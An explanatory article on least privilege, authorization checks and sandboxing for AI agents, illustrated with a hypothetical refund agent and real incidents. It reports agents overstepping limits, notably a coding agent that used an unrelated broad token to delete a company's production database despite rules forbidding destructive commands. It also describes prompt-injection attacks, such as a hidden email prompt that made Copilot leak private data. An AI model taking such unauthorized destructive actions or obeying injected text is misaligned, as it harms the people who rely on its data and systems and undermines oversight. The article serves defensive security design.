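# Least privilege and central authorization checks for AI agents

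## What are service accounts, least privilege and authorization checks?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may read, change or delete which information. Most of its ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began to share one computer and needed protection from each other. AI agents raise a new form of this problem. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, run code and act over many steps. The model itself produces only text. Other software turns that text into actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and what that software can do depends on its code and the accounts it runs under.

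In security engineering, a principal is any person, program or agent whose requests a system can allow or refuse. A permission is a principal's right to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading one folder or issuing refunds from one account.

### One refund, step by step

As a hypothetical example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Support staff type requests in ordinary English, and the agent carries them out. It has access to a ticket service, which receives customers' complaints; a billing service, which transfers the money; and a file store, which holds receipts, photographs of damaged goods and many other files. Under the shop's rules, the agent may refund up to $100, and only to the customer named in the ticket.

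In ticket 5120, a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. An employee tells the agent to refund it. The agent's software puts that instruction and the ticket's text into the model's prompt, and the model produces a tool call, a line of structured text with the name of the refund tool, the customer and the amount. The model has no account and cannot send anything, so an ordinary program on one of the shop's servers picks up the tool call and sends a request to the billing service.

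That program runs under a service account, here called "refund-agent". A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, with its own credentials and permissions. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says that the most common arrangement on its platform is for an administrator to attach an account to a machine, which lets applications running on that machine act as the account. An application that does so can access everything the account can, even what the application doesn't need. If the refund agent writes a short script to add up receipts and runs it on the same machine, the script can use the account too.

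The program sends a token, a piece of signed data that the platform issues, to show which account it runs under. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. In its manual, *Service Accounts* explains that Kubernetes places a short-lived token where the program can read it and replaces the token automatically as it ages. The program includes the token in each request as a "bearer" token, which means that whoever holds it can use it. Tokens come in several formats. Some also record the person for whom a program acts, but the one in this example identifies only refund-agent.

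The billing service must now authenticate the request, which means establishing who is making it. When Kubernetes' own server receives such a token, it checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the things the token refers to still exist, and whether the platform issued the token for this recipient. A service that a company writes itself, like the shop's billing service, can pass the token to Kubernetes for review. Kubernetes recommends this because a token then stops working as soon as someone deletes the running program it belongs to. A service that validates tokens itself keeps accepting that token until it expires.

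All of this establishes only that refund-agent is calling. A separate test, the authorization check, determines whether refund-agent may refund $40 to this customer. Google Cloud also separates the two steps. After a principal authenticates, the access system checks whether the resource's policy allows that principal to perform the action.

Many systems divide the authorization check between two components. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request, gets a decision from the policy decision point and carries it out. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardised the messages between the two. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and optional context such as the time of day, and the decision point returns true or false.

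How much the check achieves depends on what information it uses. If the billing service tests only whether refund-agent has permission to issue refunds, it will approve the $40 refund, but it would also approve a $4,000 refund to anyone. To enforce the limit, it must also check the amount, which is in the request. Checking that the refund goes to the customer named on the ticket is harder, because the ticket is in the ticket service and the billing service has no copy. If the agent supplies the name, the billing service is relying on the program it is supposed to be checking.

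### The principles of 1975

The standard reference on how to build such checks is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). At the time, every published attempt to break into a general-purpose shared computer seemed to succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, three of which matter most for agents.

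Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. The refund agent needs to read tickets and receipts and issue small refunds. It does not need to delete files or open the payroll folder, and an account without those permissions cannot do either, even if the agent goes wrong.

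A list of an account's own permissions can understate what it can do. On Google Cloud, one account may have permission to impersonate another, and Google warns that whoever can impersonate an account can access everything that account can. Similarly, if the shop's file store contains an administrator's credentials and the refund agent can read them, the agent can do whatever the administrator can. Least privilege should keep a principal's reach small, where reach means everything it can affect, directly or through credentials and other programs it can use.

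Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, where people tend to leave gaps, as well as normal running. If the shop has a nightly job that copies refunds from a spreadsheet straight into the billing database, those refunds bypass any check in the billing service. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If an administrator withdraws a permission at noon, a service that reuses a result from that morning will keep allowing requests into the afternoon.

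The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A principal starts with no access, and the rules list what it may do. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to list a permission, the system refuses something it should allow, so a user complains and an administrator soon fixes it. With a list of prohibitions, a missing entry lets the system allow something it should refuse, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

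Platforms differ in how much access they give a default service account. Kubernetes assigns one to any program that has no other service account, and when role-based access control is on, that account can do almost nothing beyond discovering which interfaces exist. Google Cloud lists the default accounts of two of its main computing services as examples of highly privileged accounts that should be treated with caution. If a developer accepts the defaults, an agent could therefore have much more access on Google Cloud than on Kubernetes. When the authorization check itself is unavailable, a system can either refuse requests, which is called failing closed, or let them through, which is called failing open.

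Some of the remaining principles also apply to agents. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where one would do, as when a refund above $100 needs a supervisor's approval. Economy of mechanism means keeping designs small and simple, because flaws in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use and people have to find them by inspection. Under least common mechanism, designers minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, which is an argument against sending every authorization check to one central component. Saltzer and Schroeder presented the principles, which can conflict, as warnings rather than absolute rules.

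Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of information security, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### The reference monitor

The classic description of a mechanism for complete mediation is slightly older than the principle itself. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it worried that an authorized user might be malicious. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what each user or program may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed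 kinds of use (read, write, execute) in the cells.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed what goes wrong without these properties by looking at GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

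Writing "never refund more than $100" in the refund agent's instructions is not enough to meet these requirements. The text of a ticket enters the same prompt and can change what the model does, so the safeguard is not tamper-proof. Nobody can test a language model on every ticket that a customer might write, either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, which lets an attacker exploit the other 1%. The instruction may make bad refunds rarer, but ordinary code outside the model should enforce the limit on every refund.

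### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still do the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its use. To let it save these, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write in its home directory, SYSX.

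The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system's check worked, but it tested the authority of the compiler, which had the right to access the billing file, and not that of the customer, who didn't. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority "stemming from two sources", the customer who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

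Simple fixes did not solve the problem. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. It could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

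The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has permission to issue refunds, and it reads text from customers, who do not have that permission. Suppose a customer adds a line to ticket 5120 saying that head office has approved a further $90 for a second customer and that the agent should pay it at once. If the model acts on that line, the program sends a refund request with a valid token. The billing service correctly authenticates refund-agent, which has permission to issue refunds. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

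Attackers have used the method on commercial products. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker with no access to the user's mailbox sent the user a message that contained a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot about the message, perhaps for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt, searched for private data and encoded it invisibly in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

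*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking the user's input so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data; it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training and careful marking of outside text can make a successful attack less likely, but in this view the model remains an "inherently confusable" deputy.

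The agent is in a worse position than the compiler. Hardy's remedy works because the customer's authority and the compiler's own can travel separately through the program. A model receives the staff's request and the customer's text as one stream, with no dependable way to attach a different authority to each, so the software around the model has to keep the authorities separate.

David C passes on a simple rule for designing that software, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Since customers cannot issue refunds, an agent that has read a customer's ticket could not issue a refund under this rule, though it could still prepare one for a member of staff to approve. This is a sound design, but staff would still do a fair part of the work that the shop hoped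 to save.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

To apply least privilege, someone has to specify what the job requires. For an ordinary program this is tedious but possible. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which has a more or less fixed purpose. The developer chooses its permissions from a set list, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An analyst can't read an agent's actions from code in the same way, because the agent chooses them at run time, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it finds along the way.

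In their example, a developer tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. Nobody could have written this list of permissions before the request came, and it has to change if the developer next asks for a summary of the same issue. The software could clear the agent's working context and derive new permissions from the new request alone, which is secure but discards what the agent had gathered. Or it could keep the old context when deriving them, which is less secure because that context now includes text from strangers.

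The software also can't simply forbid the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly read that one too, and a tool's documentation is itself a set of instructions from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load plug-ins while running, which is convenient but has troubled security engineers for decades.

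A conventional refund program would make the same two or three calls for every ticket. The refund agent might need a receipt from the file store for one ticket, an earlier complaint for another, and a script to convert a price from euros for a third. If the shop fixes the agent's permissions in advance, they must cover all of these, or the agent will be unable to finish some tickets. Software can set much tighter permissions for each ticket, but it may have to read the ticket to do so, and the ticket is where an attacker would put malicious instructions.

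## How does limiting an agent's authority limit the damage it can do?

An agent can often do more damage than its service account's permissions alone would allow, because it may also be able to use other credentials or control other programs. To find everything the agent could do, an administrator can start with the account's own permissions, then add everything that someone could do with any password, key or token the agent can read. The administrator then adds everything the agent could make other programs do by writing to a file, queue or database that they act on. These additions may give the agent access to more credentials and programs, so the administrator repeats both steps until they add nothing new.

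An agent's reach is everything it can do with its account's own permissions, plus whatever it gains through the credentials it can read and the programs it can instruct. Let R₀ be the account's own permissions. For an agent with any set of permissions R, let C(R) be what the credentials it can read allow, and let P(R) be what the programs it can instruct can do. Each round computes Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ C(Rₙ) ∪ P(Rₙ), and the reach is the first Rₙ that equals Rₙ₊₁. Mathematicians call this set a closure.

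Suppose the shop lets refund-agent read tickets, issue refunds of up to $100, and read and save files in the file store. Its only explicit permission to move money is for those refunds. The first round of the calculation adds access to every server's disk, because a developer left a script in the file store containing the token of the backup account, which can read those disks. It also adds the ability to enter a refund of any size in the billing database, because the nightly job that copies refunds there takes its spreadsheet from the file store. The second round adds the payroll system, whose password is in a configuration file on one of the disks. The third round adds nothing, so the calculation stops with payroll within the agent's reach.

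If someone deletes the script and replaces the backup account's token, refund-agent can no longer reach the server disks or payroll, even though no permission has changed. Conversely, any employee who saves a password in the file store extends the agent's reach, and a review of its permissions would show no change.

The reach is a worst case, since an agent may never find the token or try to use it. But human attackers do follow such chains. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Railway, a company that hosts other companies' programs and databases. The attacker combined several flaws, moved from system to system, and decrypted stored variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed six and a half hours after the first exploit. Programs commonly read their passwords and keys from such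 variables, so stealing them can give an attacker access to systems that Railway does not run.

### What a smaller worst case is worth

Limiting an agent's authority can reduce the expected loss from its harmful actions, even if they happen just as often. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the refund agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and takes a harmful action in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. That makes an average of 0.5 harmful events a year. If the worst possible event costs $2 million, the expected loss is at most $1 million a year. If the shop narrows the agent's authority so that the worst event costs $20,000, the expected loss is at most $10,000 a year.

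A limit of $100 per refund would not be enough by itself, because an agent stuck in a loop can issue many small refunds. Adding a cap of 200 refunds a day could limit the loss to $20,000, if staff review the refunds every evening.

The calculation assumes that harmful events are as frequent after the change as before, which is probably pessimistic because narrower permissions also make some harmful requests fail. It also assumes that nothing can cost more than the stated worst case, which is true only if the shop has correctly identified everything the agent can reach. With the backup token still in the file store, the worst case may be $2 million again, even though the refund limit works. Finally, it assumes a fixed rate of harmful events, but an attacker who finds ticket text that works will send it again.

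To get the same hundredfold reduction from a better model, the shop would need one that takes a harmful action in only 1 task per 10 million. To be 95% confident of that rate, it would have to observe about 30 million tasks without a harmful action, which would take 600 years at 50,000 tasks a year, whereas it can test a refund limit in an afternoon. The average loss also doesn't show whether a single harmful action could lose the shop $20,000, which it would survive, or $2 million, which might close it.

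### The PocketOS deletion

A stray token led to this kind of damage at a real company in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage.

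The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

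Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause, but nobody disputes the deletion request, which Railway also published.

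Abdelwahab gave Railway's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was the broadest kind Railway issues and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane had complained that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource.

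Crane was wrong about limiting tokens by environment but seems to have been largely right about limiting them by operation. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they can be used, and the only kind described as having finer permissions is meant for outside applications acting for a user. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token confined to production might still have deleted the production volume. With a token that could only change domains, the deletion request would have failed, whatever the agent was trying to do.

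Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its web dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

PocketOS got its data back. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any, and the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. The disruption lasted a weekend, but PocketOS could easily have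 lost three months of bookings. The data was recoverable because the request did not destroy the offsite copies, not because of any limit on the agent. The same token gave access to both the data and the backups on the volume.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

The two sides in the PocketOS case agree on most of the facts, but the facts of an earlier case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, are disputed. In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused it, and Amazon denied this the next day.

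The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. The sources also described another outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

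Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said in its statement that a role (a named set of permissions that people and programs can take on) was set up wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected one service in one region, and no customers asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

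By both accounts, the agent could use somebody's permissions to delete a system that customers were using. If Amazon is right, the engineer's role was broader than intended, and correcting it solves the problem. If the newspaper's sources are right, even the intended role would have been too broad for Kiro. An engineer who runs a service may well need to delete and rebuild it, but an agent asked to make a small fix does not. An agent that inherits everything its operator can do has far more authority than least privilege would allow.

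Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake is correct about the size of the worst case, but it doesn't address how often the mistake happens. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but neither side has published a rate. Even with the same permissions and error rate, using the tools for more tasks would cause more outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro.

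Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems. This is separation of privilege, the two-key principle from 1975, and it would help whichever account is correct.

### How often agents overstep

Two incidents cannot establish how common such events are, and surveys are not much better evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval in the past year. Similar shares had seen one access data it should not have, or take an unapproved action. The commentary on the results comes from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions and so benefits when companies worry about such incidents.

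These figures are weak evidence. They count organisations, so they cannot be converted into a rate per task like the one calculated above. Only 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action their agents take, so many would not know about some of the incidents the survey asked about. The answers also combine two faults that need different remedies. When an agent reads data it should not have seen, either its permissions were too broad or an authorization check failed.

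The respondents are more reliable about their own choices. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least popular option, even though most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Nandakumara's explanation is that companies find it hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to break one that works, so they put off the restrictions until they understand the agent better, and rarely get round to adding them.

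### Harm within the job's own permissions

Even if a shop sets every permission correctly, the agent can still do harm with the permissions its job requires. The refund agent must be able to issue refunds of up to $100, so it can also pay the wrong customer or accept 200 false claims in a day. It needs to read receipts and write to customers, so it can send one customer's receipt to another customer. The $20,000 worst case in the calculation consists entirely of losses from permissions the agent needs.

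The same difficulty is more serious in database maintenance, because someone who maintains a database often needs to be able to delete parts of it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer accidentally ran a command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, but the reply called these "two very different scenarios". The PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own interface, which Railway has safeguards for reversing, whereas the customer's tables had been deleted inside a database that was otherwise running normally.

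For permissions like these, designers can change what the action does without changing who may perform it. A deletion that takes effect after 48 hours does much less damage than an immediate one if someone notices in time. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss from a run of bad ones, and a sandbox can keep a script away from files and network addresses it doesn't need. Disclosure is harder to deal with because the shop can restore a deleted receipt from a backup but can't take back the information once a stranger has read it.

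An agent with hardly any permissions can still do harm if a person with more authority acts on what it writes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice "that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In this account, the agent needed only read access to the wiki. The engineer changed the website using their own permissions, so checking the agent's permissions would not have stopped the change. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also said publicly that its systems had let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have", which is an argument for limiting how much damage people, as well as agents, can do.

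### When several agents' permissions combine

One agent may act on another agent's output. Suppose a shop replaces the supervisors who approve refunds above $100 with a second agent. This approval agent cannot issue refunds. It reads the evidence for each claim from a folder and records yes or no. The refund agent can issue a large refund only after a yes, but it can also save files in that folder. An administrator who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong. Together, the permissions let the refund agent write the evidence for its own request, so the approval is no longer an independent check.

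In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to detect such combinations before anything goes wrong. The theory represents a company's agents as points in a graph. An arrow from one agent to another means the first could influence the second, either by writing to something the second reads or by communicating with it directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is the same kind of closure as reach, but it grows only through other agents, so it would not have accounted for the token at PocketOS.

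Parisel looks for three dangerous patterns. In "authorization composition", an agent that can approve access can also influence the agent that would use it. In "decision manipulation", the agent that wants access can influence the one that approves it, as in the shop. The third pattern connects areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as financial controls and production software. A system satisfies least autonomy if it contains none of these patterns, someone has explicitly authorized every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy spans too much of the company.

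Parisel adds a measure of distance to avoid drawing an arrow for every shared file. The company's resources form a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0) and divisions, departments and individual resources further down. The distance between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that is larger for sensitive resources. Each further level that two resources share divides the distance, before F is applied, by four. When agents share a resource, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read, and draws an arrow only if that distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

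In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a queue. A second agent reads the evidence, decides whether to release something the first agent wants, and can also read a deployment policy. The report belongs to Finance and the policy to Engineering, and the lowest branch containing both is at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This equals the example's threshold, so under the theory the arrow is drawn and the case counts as decision manipulation.

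The distance measure can stop warning about an influence that still exists. If an administrator takes away the second agent's access to the deployment policy, the first agent can still feed that agent false evidence. But everything that counts towards the distance is now in Finance, at depth 2, so the greatest distance falls to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, and the arrow and the warning disappear. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary least privilege and other local controls. In the shop, where both agents handle refunds in the same small department, the theory could therefore miss the problem it describes unless the shop set a low threshold.

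A low threshold also causes problems. Parisel deliberately assumes the worst case, in which any two agents that can communicate may influence each other in both directions, because even a reply to a delegated task can contain a prompt injection. An agent's effective autonomy also includes every action of every agent it can reach, whether or not any real sequence of steps would lead to that action. In a company whose agents all share a message channel, a low threshold could connect nearly all of them, and administrators would have to sort through the warnings by hand. The theory has been applied only to an invented company, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be useful in a real one.

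The shop can fix its own case without the mathematics by having the approval agent read the customer's complaint and photographs directly from the ticket service, where the refund agent has no permission to change them. The customer could still lie or hide instructions in the ticket, so for large refunds a supervisor is a safer second approver than the approval agent.

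## How is the code an agent runs kept to the resources it needs?

When the refund agent writes a script, perhaps to convert a price from euros, the script can use the agent's service account and open every file the agent's program can open. Nobody reads the script before it runs. It may contain a mistake or a command that a customer hid in a ticket, and it may install a library that a stranger wrote.

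A sandbox confines a running program to listed files, network addresses and system functions. The operating system enforces these limits on the program and any others it starts, whatever code the model writes. Engineers build sandboxes from several layers, most of them older than AI agents.

### Separate users

An operating system keeps people's files apart by giving each person a user account, and an administrator can create accounts for programs too. If the shop runs the conversion script as a new user that owns one empty folder, the script can't open files that only the agent's own user may read. It can still read anything that all users may read and connect to any address on the network.

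An early success of this method was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. A login server needs full control of its machine to start a session for any user, but it also has to process messages from strangers who have not logged in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) described a version of OpenSSH split into two processes. A small monitor keeps the special privileges, and a second process with very few privileges handles the strangers' messages, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the second process gains little. The split protected against flaws in earlier versions, including some discovered only after it was built. OpenSSH later made the split mandatory, with the second process running as a special user inside an empty directory until someone logs in.

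Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, creates two extra Windows users and runs commands as these users instead of as the developer. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from one of them. OpenAI needed the separate users because Windows Firewall can apply a rule to a user or a program file, but can't single out the copies of Python or Git that Codex has started under the developer's account.

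### File limits and system-call filters

Other tools limit a single program without creating a new user. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program give up access to all but a few folders before it runs something else. Bubblewrap, also for Linux, gives a program a private view of the disk, and macOS has a similar tool called Seatbelt.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a simple sandbox for an agent's shell commands. The commands can write only in a working directory set aside for the task, and can read and run files only from a fixed list of system folders. The launcher also removes the network connection, prevents the commands from gaining extra privileges and stops them after a time limit. The sandbox doesn't need administrator rights. A command could still delete everything in the working directory, so a filter rejects text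 that matches known patterns for mass deletion. The filter is the weakest part, because a script can delete files in ways that match no pattern.

File limits do little to protect the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start other programs and so on. Linux has hundreds of these calls, and a flaw in one might let a program take over the kernel and remove every other limit. A system-call filter such as Linux's seccomp lets a program make only the calls on a list, so the program can't exploit flaws in the others. File limits are still needed because the filter generally can't distinguish between files, so a script allowed to open a receipt could also open the payroll.

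### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the network and of other running programs, but the program still uses the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. gVisor, which Google developed, falls between a container and a virtual machine. It uses an ordinary program to answer most system calls in place of the host's kernel.

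Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products in their default settings on one Linux server. In Daytona, which uses containers, code ran directly on the host's kernel, so it could try to exploit any published, unpatched kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Daytona also applied no system-call filter. In E2B, which uses microVMs, the program that runs each virtual machine could make only 55 kinds of system call to the host, while gVisor's limit was 84.

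They also checked 14 openings that past attacks on Linux have used. Code could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in Daytona, and 11 and 12 in the other two microVM products. An attack through a reachable opening may still fail, depending partly on the kernel version inside the sandbox. Still, the counts suggest that buyers should look at a product's default settings as well as whether it uses virtual machines.

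Even a perfect virtual machine doesn't protect whatever its owner connects to it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM for running coding agents on a Mac, which automatically shares the current project folder with the agent. Prasakis accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. Sharing the folder is hard to avoid because a coding agent has to change the project. OpenAI decided against Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, for the same reason. Wiesen writes that Codex has to work directly on the developer's own files and tools, and that Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

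Agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines, according to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's design moves the software that enforces the file and network rules into a second virtual machine, with hardware protection between the two. An agent that takes over the first machine completely still can't change the rules or erase the log.

### Limiting network connections

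Companies can limit an agent's code to a few servers by sending its traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy checks each requested host name against a list of allowed hosts and refuses any that aren't on it. This works only if the code can't reach the network any other way, which is the old requirement of complete mediation applied to network traffic.

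OpenAI's first Windows sandbox did not meet that requirement. The engineers wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, which they generally needed to install firewall rules. Instead, they pointed the proxy settings to a dead address and placed dummy versions of two remote-login tools where the system would find them first. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself, and Wiesen calls the protection only "advisory". The current version asks for administrator rights during setup to create the separate users and the firewall rules.

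Even if code can't bypass a proxy, the proxy can't ensure that connections to allowed hosts are harmless. According to Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, the built-in proxy normally has access to the host's name but not the encrypted contents. If a developer allows a broad site such as github.com, malicious code may be able to send stolen data to an account there. Anthropic adds that code could disguise a connection to an unlisted host as one to a listed host.

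### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. Suppose the shop's conversion script has no network access but can write to any file its user owns. It could add a command to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time the developer opens one, that command would run outside the sandbox and could connect to any server.

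Now suppose that the script can write only in its own folder but can connect to anything. It cannot alter the host, but it can read a key elsewhere on the disk and send it to an attacker. The shop could also limit what the script can read, but a script needs many system files and libraries, and the more folders the shop allows, the more likely one is to contain a secret. Most coding agents place few limits on reading and rely on network limits to keep secrets from getting out.

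### One command in Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose a developer at the shop turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to add currency conversion to the refund program. The agent decides to install a library with npm, a tool that downloads JavaScript packages. A package can include a setup script, which npm may run right after the download. The sandbox applies to npm and to anything npm starts, including that script.

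The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. A few files in the project folder stay read-only, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, runs automatically. A command that could change these files might give itself more permissions or get its code to run outside the sandbox later. But by default, the command can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the developer has blocked access to them.

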